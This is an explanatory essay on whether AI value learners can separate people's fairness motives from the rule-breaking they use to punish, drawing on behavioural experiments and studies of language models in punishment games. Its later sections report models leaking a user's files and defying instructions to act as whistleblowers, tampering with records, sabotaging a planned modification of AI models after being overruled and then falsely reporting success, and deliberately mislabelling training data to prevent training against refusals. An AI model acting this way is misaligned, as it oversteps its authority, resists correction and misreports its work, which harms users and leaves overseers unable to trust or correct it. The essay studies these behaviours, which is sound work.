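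In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), groups voted on whom their members could punish. No group voted to allow fines on high contributors, while most eventually allowed fines on low ones. The votes suggest that most people don't endorse antisocial punishment, but a minority that wanted it would have been outvoted. The majority's rejection can't show that the minority was acting by mistake, and neither can the learner's average reward function.

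### Which mistake is worse?

If a learner dismisses an enforcer's real motive as noise, the enforcer gets an assistant that always reports honestly. The enforcer loses some influence over stingy people but can notice this and object. The opposite mistake is harder to contain. If someone misreads the dice a quarter of the time and the learner infers that they want to lie, the assistant will lie every time the situation arises, not just a quarter of the time, and the people who lose money may never find out.

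Honesty is therefore a sensible default when the evidence is thin, but how much evidence would justify lying depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose that lying for someone who only slipped is 20 times as bad as staying honest for a steady enforcer. The assistant should then lie only if the odds that its user is an enforcer are better than 20 to 1. In the example with 10 enforcers and 31 people who rarely slip, one harmful lie brings the odds to 9 to 1, which isn't enough. Two harmful lies in two reports bring them to about 250 to 1, which is.

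The balance is different for punishment that breaks no rule, because a minority can have a large effect on everyone else. Bruhin and colleagues point out that a few people willing to punish free-riders can get a selfish majority to cooperate. If every player in a public goods game had an assistant that followed the average person's preferences, the assistants might never punish free-riders. The group could then lose the threat that had sustained its cooperation, even though each assistant would be right about most users.

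Odds of 250 to 1 are also evidence only against the lie being a slip. Someone who lies out of self-serving bias may lie again as reliably as someone who lies on principle, so an assistant that has ruled out noise still has to find out whether its user would endorse the lie.

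## Can a machine learn the fairness aim without learning the rule-breaking?

A recipient who falsely reports a die roll of 1 cuts a stingy sender's bonus, but also tells a lie. A learner that has to classify the whole act as a value, a bias or noise will either copy the lie or ignore the wish behind it. It could instead treat the act as evidence about how wrong the sender's split was, what the recipient wanted, and how much the recipient cares about the rule against lying. An assistant that had estimated these separately could look for an honest way to penalize the sender.

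### Judging the offence and the punisher together

People seem to make a similar joint judgment when they watch an authority punish someone. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, model an observer who has to work out both how wrong the punished act was and why the authority punished it. The observer assumes that the authority gave each possible response a score. Leaving out some scaling constants, the score is:

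U = t × (effect on the target) + j × (proportionality) + s × (effect on the authority)

The effect on the target is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative for harsher punishments. The weight t is the authority's bias, which is positive if they want to protect the target and negative if they want to hurt them. Proportionality is highest when the severity of the response matches the wrongness of the act, and the weight j measures how much the authority cares about proportionality. The weight s measures how selfish the authority is. The authority picks a response according to the noisy-choice formula, and the observer infers the wrongness of the act and the three weights from that response.

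A simplified example shows how these conclusions depend on each other. Suppose fair-minded authorities punish 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones, while hostile authorities punish 90% of both. An observer sees an authority punish someone, and starts at 50% on any question she is unsure about. If she is sure that the authority is fair-minded, she becomes 90% confident that the act was wrong. If she is instead sure that the act was harmless, she becomes 90% confident that the authority is hostile. If she is unsure about both, she ends up 64% confident that the act was wrong and 64% confident that the authority is hostile.

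Radkani and colleagues tested the model with stories about imaginary societies, so that participants would have no existing opinions. In one story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated the wrongness of daxing and Paji's motives on seven-point scales, before and after learning what Paji did.

The first study had 358 participants. When the story described the authority as just and gave no details about the act, participants rated the act 1.3 points more wrong if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. When the authority cared little about justice, the difference was only about 0.7 points. When the story described the act as clearly wrong, participants rated authorities who punished it 2.2 points more concerned with justice than those who did nothing. When the act was harmless, they rated authorities who punished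 it about 1.5 points less concerned with justice.

Two further studies, with 535 and 361 participants, varied the authority's relationship with the target and whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. People learned more about the wrongness of an act when the target's ally punished it. Authorities who lost by punishing seemed less selfish and slightly more just. A model fitted only to the first study predicted most of these results, but not that authorities who lost by punishing would seem more just. Its predictions correlated with the changes in people's beliefs at 0.87 for wrongness and 0.77 for concern with justice. For a simpler model based only on the harm to the target, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.45. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, had found a similar pattern among 100 people, using an earlier model that left out selfishness.

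The model has no term for rules that the punisher breaks. Adding one would mean subtracting r × (rules broken) from the score, where r measures how much the punisher cares about the rule. An observer who thought the recipient of 2 shekels was scrupulously honest would then take the false report as a sign that the recipient found the split outrageous, while one who thought the recipient had no complaint about the split would take it as a sign that the recipient lies easily. This is an extrapolation, because the punishers in the experiments were authorities with an accepted right to punish, and all the participants were adults in the United States.

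### Opposite lessons from the same punishment

In a fourth experiment, participants read that an authority had harshly punished someone for daxing on each of four days. At the start, some were told that daxing was harmful, others that it was harmless, and others only that the authority cared about justice. Those told that daxing was harmful and those told that the authority cared about justice ended up agreeing that daxing was wrong and the authority was just. But those told that daxing was harmful and those told it was harmless remained 2.0 points apart about daxing, and also came to disagree by about 1.7 points about whether the authority cared about justice.

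The disagreement in this experiment could spread without anyone reasoning badly. As Saxe explains in MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), even rational people who start with different beliefs may not end up agreeing when they see the same evidence.

The same could happen to two value learners. If one starts with a firm assumption that a stingy split is harmless, it will treat the lies that follow as evidence of spite, while a learner that firmly assumes the split is wrong will treat them as evidence of a concern for fairness. More lies of the same kind need not make their conclusions converge. Joint inference therefore still needs assumptions that behaviour can't supply, as Mindermann and Armstrong's proof implies, although it makes these assumptions easier to see and dispute.

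Punishers also know that other people are judging them. In *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022) model punishers who consider what an audience will conclude about their motives. The model accounts for Rai's finding that people were less likely to punish an unfair stranger when offered a small payment to do so. They may have held back because taking the payment would have made them look selfish, but a learner that ignored the audience might conclude that they disliked money.

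### Learning someone else's taste for punishment

People can also learn how much another person wants to punish unfairness, and their own behaviour shifts as they learn. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 200 people answered ultimatum-game offers for themselves, then for another receiver, the "Teacher", and then for themselves again. After each decision on the Teacher's behalf, participants saw what the Teacher would have preferred. All the Teachers tended to reject offers that gave them too little. Half of the participants had a Teacher who also rejected offers that gave the Teacher too much.

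Hardly anyone turns down an unfair offer in their own favour, because it means giving up most of the money. Yet people whose Teacher rejected such offers became more willing to reject them too. Compared with the other group, their rejections rose by 10 percentage points for offers of about 70% of the money and by 15 points for offers of about 90%. They also came to rate these offers about one point less fair on a seven-point scale.

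Zhang and colleagues compared seven models of how participants learned. The simplest reinforcement-learning models store a separate value for accepting and rejecting each type of offer, and adjust it after feedback. The model that fitted best instead infers the two weights in the Fehr–Schmidt function, α for the dislike of being behind and γ for the dislike of being ahead. If the Teacher would reject 70 out of 100, then accepting must score below zero:

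70 − 40γ < 0, so γ > 1.75

With γ at 1.75, accepting 90 out of 100 would score 90 − 80 × 1.75 = −50. The learner can therefore predict that the Teacher would reject that offer too without having seen it happen, which it couldn't do if it only stored a separate value for each offer.

A second experiment withheld feedback on the most unequal offers to test whether participants would generalise what they had learned. Participants whose Teacher rejected offers of about 70% still became 12 percentage points more likely to reject offers of about 90%, relative to the other group. Reinforcement learning can produce some generalisation if it spreads what it learns to similar offers, but in the first experiment such a model fitted less well than one that inferred the Teacher's preferences.

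The journal's reviewers called the evidence incomplete. No group had an indifferent Teacher, so part of the difference may have come from people learning to accept generous offers from a Teacher who always accepted them. An earlier experiment included an indifferent Teacher and found that punishment changed little in that condition, but it tested only offers that gave the receiver the smaller share.

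In that experiment, reported in *Learning moral values* (FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps, 2018), participants who received unfair splits at first mostly chose compensation over punishment. After making decisions for someone who wanted to punish, they punished more themselves. They had learned the other person's method of restoring fairness, along with whatever they learned about the aim. A machine that learns from people who enforce fairness by lying could learn to lie in the same way.

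### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

One way to avoid this is to record why a person values something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that human values form a hierarchy, where people want some things because they expect them to lead to others. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. A standard IRL system that sees her get vaccinated may infer that she finds vaccination itself rewarding. It would then have no reason to predict that she wants to avoid people who have the flu, or that she would skip the vaccination if she were already immune.

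The paper gives a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome is the difference o makes to that outcome's probability, multiplied by how much the person cares about that outcome. If avoiding the flu is worth 100 points to Miriam and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, vaccination is worth 15 points to her, or nothing if she is already immune.

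The formula applies to the false report too. Suppose that cutting the sender's bonus is worth 4 points to the recipient, while lying in itself is worth −3. The lie is certain to cut the bonus and an honest report never does, so the lie scores −3 + 4 = 1. A learner that stores only the total records that this person prefers the false report by one point. That learner would still recommend lying if the experimenter fixed the sender's bonus in advance, even though the lie could no longer cut it. A learner that stored the two values separately would now score the lie at −3.

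The hierarchy also shows when an act rests on a mistaken belief. For example, a lie meant to teach the sender a lesson achieves nothing if the sender never hears of it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should act on what someone wants or on what they would want if their beliefs were accurate. The definition of an endorsed value supports the second option, but a user who has just given the system an instruction may disagree.

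A learner can keep fairness and honesty separate without a full hierarchy. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes first learning what each value means, for example from questionnaires, and then learning from a person's choices how they combine the values. One person might give the first value twice the weight of the second. Such a learner would classify a false report as dishonest before it saw anyone make one. But the learned weights would not show whether the person cared about cutting the sender's pay for its own sake or for some further purpose.

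### Would people take an honest alternative?

One lie can't reveal the two parts of its score. A recipient for whom the cut is worth 4 and the lie costs 3 behaves just like someone for whom the cut is worth 1 and the lie costs nothing. Both lie 73% of the time if β is 1 and the only alternative is an honest report. So does someone who values the cut at half a point and gets another half a point from defying the rule. They behave differently when they can also cut the bonus honestly, at no cost:

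| Cutting the bonus | Telling the lie | Cuts it honestly | Lies | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −3 | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| +1 | 0 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 31% | 51% | 19% |

An honest assistant can fully serve the people in the first two rows. The person in the second row lies often but gets nothing extra from it, so an honest cut is worth just as much to them. Only the person in the third row loses something if the assistant refuses to lie. A learner therefore needs to find out whether its user gets anything from the lie that an honest method wouldn't provide, and doesn't need to prove that the user dislikes lying.

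People often change their method when they have another way to put things right. In five studies with 1,010 participants, *Why we don't always punish* (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019) found that people preferred compensating the victim to punishing the offender, and no longer favoured punishment once they could compensate the victim in full. This suggests that many people who punish in simpler games want a fair outcome more than they want the offender to suffer. But the rules allowed all of these responses, and Peleg and colleagues' students still cheated after rejecting an unfair offer.

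### Measuring respect for rules

The other way to separate the two parts is to measure whether people follow a rule when they have no other reason to. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments that did this with 14,034 people. In the main task, participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with $1 and lost 5 cents every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds. Someone who waited typically earned $0.35, while someone who went straight through earned $0.85. No one checked for or punished violations, and breaking the rule hurt nobody.

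Even so, 70% of people waited. The share was 58% when participants first had to answer questions about the payoffs, which made the cost of waiting more obvious, and 60% in an abstract version without a traffic light. These people can't have been protecting anyone or avoiding a penalty, but they may have followed the rule because they thought others would, or would expect them to.

Gächter and colleagues therefore asked more participants what they would do if various shares of other people broke the rule, or disapproved of breaking it. About 23% would wait no matter how many others broke the rule, and about 22% no matter how few disapproved. The researchers treat these figures as a lower limit on the share of people who respect rules for their own sake. They then added other motives to the task. When breaking the rule also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, compliance rose from 55%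 to 61%. It reached 78% when rule-breakers also had a 90% chance of losing their earnings.

Many other samples produced similar rates of rule-following. One exception was a 2021 run in which only 25% followed the rule. The supplement to *Why people follow rules* attributes this to poor data, since 60% of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before.

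A learner could use such a task to infer how strong the fairness motive must have been for a recipient to lie despite respecting rules. If it knows that the recipient's respect for rules weighs 3 points against lying, a 73% rate of lying implies that cutting the bonus is worth 4 points to the recipient. If respect for rules has no weight, the same rate implies that the cut is worth only 1.

This inference can fail in two ways. First, waiting at a light and telling the truth are different rules, and somebody may respect only one of them. Gächter and colleagues also gave different motives to different people, so their experiments can't show how the motives combine in one person. Second, unfair treatment may weaken respect for the rule itself. Someone whose dislike of lying falls from 3 to 0 when they open a stingy envelope will lie 73% of the time even if the cut is worth just 1 point to them.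 A learner that had measured their honesty before the unfair treatment would greatly overestimate how much they care about fairness.

An experimenter could check for this by giving people the traffic-light task just after an unfair split. Driving through the light can't affect the sender, so extra violations would suggest that the person had stopped caring about rules. Houser and colleagues' coin toss, which also didn't affect the dictator's money, produced weak evidence of this effect.

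### When only the lie will work

Separate estimates don't remove the dilemma when there is no honest alternative. In Leib and colleagues' task, a recipient who values the cut at 4 points and dislikes lying by 3 still comes out one point ahead by lying. An assistant that knew both numbers exactly and maximised the total would lie. If it shouldn't, the rule against lying has to come from something other than this person's trade-off.

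A machine might learn the rule against lying from people who follow it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer the unstated constraints experts obey. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version that starts with a known reward and assumes that the expert pursues it while obeying the constraint. That assumption is wrong for people who break rules to enforce fairness. A learner trained only on their behavior would infer that no rule against lying applied.

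A more suitable approach treats both norms and desires as possible causes of an act, as *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) does. The learner can then attribute an honest report made at a personal loss to a norm, and an occasional lie to a strong desire. Penalties are also evidence of norms. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) points out that sanctions both show that a norm exists and give people a reason to follow it. If onlookers accept a loss to punish liars, the learner has reason to think the rule still applies to people with a grievance.

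Language models are not yet good at this kind of learning. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed them in simulated cafés, shops and other communities, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as a required direction of travel. A red X marked anyone who broke it. After 200 steps of practice, the best model completed its tasks without a violation in 55.3% of test runs. Models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned but struggled to learn from sanctions on others, which are mostly what a learner studying human enforcement would see.

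Developers can also write the rule down. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a design by Neufeld in which an agent keeps running estimates of each act's expected reward and expected number of violations. It narrows its options to the acts with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the most rewarding of these. In the dice task, such an assistant would report honestly however much its user wanted the sender punished. If it found an honest way to cut the bonus, it would use it.

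A written rule may work badly if the learner has only seen people achieve the aim by breaking it. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added rules to simulated robots that had learned from demonstrations. One rule told a walking robot to keep to the right in corridors. When the rule was weighted heavily enough to produce 96% compliance, no training run reached a 50% success rate at the task. In another task, about 78% of the training states violated at least one new rule, and the paper warns that a low violation rate doesn't show that the robot can do the task while following the rules. An assistant trained on people who enforce fairness dishonestly could likewise become honest by giving up on fairness, so developers should test for both honesty and fairness.

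### When breaking the rule is the point

In 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. They wanted to be served where white customers were, which the rule forbade. A learner that separated their aim from their rule-breaking and looked for a permitted alternative might suggest that they eat somewhere else, which would have meant accepting the unfairness they were protesting.

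Other protesters, such as people who block a road to demand a new law, usually don't object to the rule they break. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, they value the blockade for its impact on public attention, and many would presumably hold a lawful march if it worked as well. Often it wouldn't, because the protesters' willingness to be arrested is part of what makes the protest persuasive. In this case, the learner can describe the aim and the method separately, but it can't replace the method without losing some of the effect.

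The false report of 1 differs from both protests because the recipient lies in secret, so the lie doesn't challenge the rule against lying or draw attention to the unfair split. For most recipients who lie to harm the sender, honesty is therefore probably an obstacle to what they want, and an honest way to penalize the sender should satisfy them. The exceptions would be people who enjoy deceiving someone, like the person in the third row of the table.

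A learner could look at how people break a rule to judge whether the breach is part of what they value. The evidence that it is becomes much stronger when someone breaks the rule openly, says which rule or policy is unfair and accepts the penalty. Even then, an assistant can't simply break the rule on a protester's behalf, because the protester would no longer be taking the risk that made the act persuasive.

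## What have AI systems learned from people about enforcing fairness?

Some AI systems learn about fairness by inferring a reward function from people's behavior. This approach has produced only small demonstrations so far, and the one closest to this topic uses a cooking game. Language models instead pick up human attitudes from their training text and from people's ratings of their answers.

### Learning to share onions

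Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, had 300 adults in the United States (190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino) play three one-minute rounds of a cooking game. Two cooks made onion soup in adjoining kitchens, and each scored 10 points per soup. The cook on the right had to walk much farther for onions. The cook on the left could help by leaving onions on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time away from their own soups. Participants didn't know that the other cook was always a computer program.

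In the first round, which everyone played on the left, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to fit a reward function to each group's movements after they picked up an onion. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 to the Latino group and 0.08 to the White group.

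The difference carried over to six new kitchen layouts without further training. The researchers also transferred the rewards to a different task, in which an agent with a regular salary could give money to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino group's weights donated more often. But the researchers had to specify by hand that money should be treated like onions, and they did not test whether people from the two groups also differed in the money game.

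The reward function in the money game counts only whether each agent has any money. An agent with 20 units therefore gains nothing from raising a partner from 1 unit to 10, except as insurance against the partner running out later. The reward function can represent a wish to keep others from having nothing, but not a preference for equal shares, however strongly the players held one.

Group averages are also a poor guide to how generous an individual will be. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, a preprint by Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), reports that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. On average, Latino participants shared more than White participants by 0.40 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 61% of the time, so an assistant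 that guessed its user's generosity from ethnicity would often be wrong. Culture may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because sharing was related to gender, and women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group.

The researchers measured players' actions but didn't ask about their beliefs or intentions. A player who shared may have cared about fairness, or may just have been responding to the other cook's repeated calls for help. Sharing also changed quickly. Players who received help in the second round shared about twice as much in the third, while those who received none shared about as much as before. The IRL model used only the first round, so it learned a level of generosity that many players abandoned minutes later. The data don't show which level they would endorse.

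Sharing an onion corrects an unfair situation without punishing anyone or breaking a rule. Oliveira and colleagues recognise that an agent trained this way could also learn a group's prejudices. They suggest filtering what the agent learns and does, which would require someone to decide what to block.

### Language models as onlookers

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with four language models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) in a third-party punishment game. Each model played the game 1,017 times, each time with the age, gender and personality scores of a different human participant. An allocator split 30 points with another player, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. An onlooker had 10 points and could give up a randomly set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the allocator's earnings.

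People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished far more often than people did. Their punishment jumped between an even 15–15 split and a 16–14 split, then stayed about as high up to 20–10. They were also less sensitive to price, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, responded to price more like people did.

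It is hard to say what a model gives up by punishing, because it can't spend its points on anything. But the people in this experiment also had little at stake, at 0.01 yuan per point, and they still punished less when punishing took more points. The models seem to have learned that unfairness deserves punishment better than they learned how people weigh punishing it against other things. An assistant that enforced fairness this way would penalise a stranger for a tiny advantage almost regardless of how much its user lost by it.

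Liu and colleagues also found that asking people and models to report their emotions made both punish more. The increase was larger in three of the models than in people, and o3-mini's was about the same as people's. The researchers take this as causal evidence that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model continues the text it is given, and once it has written a very negative number for its feelings, punishing is the most human-like way to continue.

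Language models can reproduce a typical human response while losing the variation between people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gives an extreme example.

In the paper's third study, the median participant gave 0 cents to someone who had judged individuals by group statistics and 15 cents to someone who had treated the groups as equal. Anthropic's Claude gave exactly those amounts in every trial, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 15 cents almost regardless of what the person had done. A learner that treated Claude's answers as human data would correctly predict the typical person's choice but wrongly conclude that nobody disagrees.

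### Sanctions in groups of models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put seven copies of a model into a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. In the group with sanctions, one token could either give another member one token or take three away. The researchers compared the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues:

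| | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 69% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence. But preferring rewards may be sensible, because a reward in this game only moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total. The paper's main conclusion is that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. o1-mini's results fit this well, but o3-mini at medium reasoning never free-rode, and o1-preview completed only one run.

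DeepSeek-V3 punished readily in Liu and colleagues' game, where an onlooker could only punish or do nothing. In this study, it gave about 20 rewards for every punishment. What a model seems to have learned about enforcement therefore depends heavily on the options it has. The same is true of people, who punish less when they can compensate the victim.

When punishment is the only sanction available, it helps groups of people but not groups of models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the public goods game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The punishment option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2 in the human data, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in the models.

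Three of the six model sizes fined generous players more than stingy ones. Agents fined in one round were no more likely to fine others in the next, so revenge doesn't explain this. The largest model fined stingy players more, but contributions still fell slightly. Teo cautions that the results on who got fined were unstable, and that the software recorded a fine of zero whenever it couldn't parse an answer.

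*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve models that anyone can download, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The option to punish with fines lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on fines, and two Qwen3 models never fined anyone.

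These groups had much less free-riding to correct than human groups do. Without punishment, ten of the eleven models that Bin Tareaf could compare still gave about half their tokens or more in the last round, and four gave at least 97%. Fines can't raise contributions much from those levels, which explains why punishment did not help but not why it did harm.

It is also unclear whether such models are applying a value or repeating experiments they have read about. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, including offers of 10. Qwen3-32B started rejecting offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the usual human one rather than the 40 points set by the new payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two listed actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation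 by 58 percentage points. All these models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the leading models may behave differently.

### A generous view of enforcers

A language model that helps to infer people's values has to interpret their motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 interpret the motives of a whistleblower in a story. Compared with human raters, all four rated the whistleblower as more concerned with others (by 0.59 to 1.59 scale points), less self-interested and less competitive. Five models from other developers had shown the same pattern in an earlier study.

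A value learner built on such a model would probably lean towards assuming, without evidence about the particular person, that someone who breaks rules to enforce fairness is acting on a value they endorse. The models may not be wrong, since human raters could be too cynical and a fictional whistleblower has no true motive to check. But designers should know about this assumption, because people who start with different assumptions about a punisher can draw opposite conclusions from the same punishment.

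*Mind the Gap* reports that models tend to follow general rules in moral dilemmas but predict that social bonds will sway people's choices. A model could therefore learn to predict how people enforce fairness without learning to enforce it the same way.

### Agents that report their users

None of these games let a model break a rule to punish someone. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) comes a little closer by separating broken promises that benefit the model from those that leave it worse off but help the group, though neither kind is aimed at a wrongdoer. The closest AI behaviour to breaking rules to enforce fairness is unauthorised whistleblowing, in which an AI agent discovers apparent wrongdoing during its work and reports it without permission.

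*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for such behaviour in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 without telling his investors. In one run, at Marcus's request, GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading notice, and then found stronger evidence of the payment. It passed details from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. After Marcus told it to take no further action, it warned investors not to rely on the notice.

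GPT-5.5 leaked private files and disobeyed its user to try to protect people from a fraud. But in other runs, it altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against Marcus. It did this in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues counted the tampering but not the leaks, so the experiment doesn't show how common the whistleblowing was.

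Other tests have produced similar reports. In a message that Willison published from a 2025 test called SnitchBench, a model alleged that a drug company had concealed at least 12 deaths in a clinical trial. In *Why did my model do that*, a model asked to improve a company's email to investors discovered that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes added a warning to the email, sometimes refused to continue, and sometimes just improved the email. If a person responded so differently to the same facts, an observer would be unsure which response, if any, reflected a settled value.

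Lynch and colleagues counted interventions in another simulation. In it, a research team planned to remove an AI model's internal representations of introspection, and the agent running the work had already objected and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. In one, it replaced a file with zeros so that the procedure would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. Most other models that interfered told the team. GPT-5.5 did this in 7 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5.

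The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one against only a few models, so the counts can't be used to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Most people agree that Marcus was cheating his investors, but many would see nothing wrong in the team's plan. An agent that corrects what it takes to be wrongdoing imposes its own view of what is wrong.

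### False labels for a good cause

Another of Lynch and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the false report in 1. A model acting as a judge read transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction, such as helping to run a system for surveilling citizens. The judge had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant, but the judge learned that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse such instructions. Like the recipient of a stingy envelope, the judge could change an outcome it objected to only by reporting something false.

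Several Claude models usually gave the false label. The researchers then varied the instructions, with 90 calls per model in each version:

| Instructions to the judge | False labels, Claude Mythos Preview | False labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label would discourage such refusals | 86% | 74% |
| The false label would discourage such refusals | 17% | 3% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 7% | 7% |
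| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4% | 17% |

Carelessness can't explain the difference between the first two rows, because the transcripts and the correct answer were the same. The judges also often mentioned the effect on training in their written reasoning. When they could decline openly, they mostly did, which suggests that they usually wanted to avoid contributing to the outcome and didn't need to lie to do it. But Opus 4.8 still gave a false label about one time in six. The stricter definition also led Mythos Preview to give no usable label in 76% of calls, mostly because it refused.

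Models from other developers gave fewer false labels under the original instructions, from 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14% for Kimi K2.6. But every transcript showed Claude refusing for reasons that Claude models tend to treat as important, so other models might give more false labels when the transcripts involve different issues.

The experiment doesn't show where the judges learned this. They may have learned it from human writing, which includes many stories about admirable officials who falsify a form to save somebody. Training a model to give weight to harm could also produce the behaviour without any human example of lying for a good cause.

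### Settling the matter by written rule

Developers write down whether a model may act as an enforcer rather than leaving it to infer this from human behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, as Lynch and colleagues quote it, forbids models from taking on aims of their own. One such aim is "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and the spec gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. If a user asks for help with something illegal, the model should refuse.

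Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* sets out how Claude should behave and why. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the new version also contains absolute limits, such as never giving meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. Lynch and colleagues read the constitution as recommending the same response to Marcus as OpenAI's rule, which is to raise concerns or decline to continue, and not to take unauthorised action with a user's data. Under the constitution, Claude also shouldn't deceive the people it works for or secretly sabotage their tasks. Either document allows a model to be concerned about investors' losses but not to leak files to protect them.

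The strongest reason for such a rule is that the model may be wrong about the user. Suppose an agent reviews a million businesses and one in 1,000 is committing serious fraud. If it detects 95% of frauds and wrongly suspects 1% of honest businesses, it will report 950 guilty businesses and 9,990 innocent ones. An innocent user can recover fairly easily from a refusal but can't undo a leak. Someone could also plant false documents to make an agent report a rival.

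A simple rule also makes misbehaviour easier to recognise. A reader commenting on *Claude's new constitution* argues that if a model has complicated goals, its developers can't treat a failure to cooperate as a clear warning, because the model can always offer a complicated justification. The judges that gave false labels offered moral reasons for doing so, which would not matter under a rule against false reports.

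The main argument against the rule is that it can leave victims unprotected. If GPT-5.5 had only refused, Marcus could have sent the misleading notice himself. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI systems inside companies will have access to evidence of misconduct in files, messages and logs, and that relying on human whistleblowers has shortcomings. It acknowledges that today's AI whistleblowing is unintended and that nobody has trained models to match their reports to the strength of the evidence, but says developers could probably do this.

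That is a good argument for building a reporting system, but a weak one for letting current models improvise. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes a system more like an auditor, with permission to look for wrongdoing and report it. An authorised channel would let a model expose wrongdoing without breaking a rule. Lawmakers and courts would still have to decide who is liable for a wrongful report, and whether whistleblower protections cover people who delegate the reporting to a machine.

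A written rule doesn't guarantee compliance either. Lynch and colleagues observed GPT-5.5 warning investors despite the Model Spec, and Claude models giving false labels despite the constitution. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals.

### Does teaching the reasons help?

Anthropic's constitution explains the reasons for its principles, whereas earlier versions mostly listed the principles. According to The Decoder, the company uses the document to generate training data. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will behave well in situations that no rule mentions.

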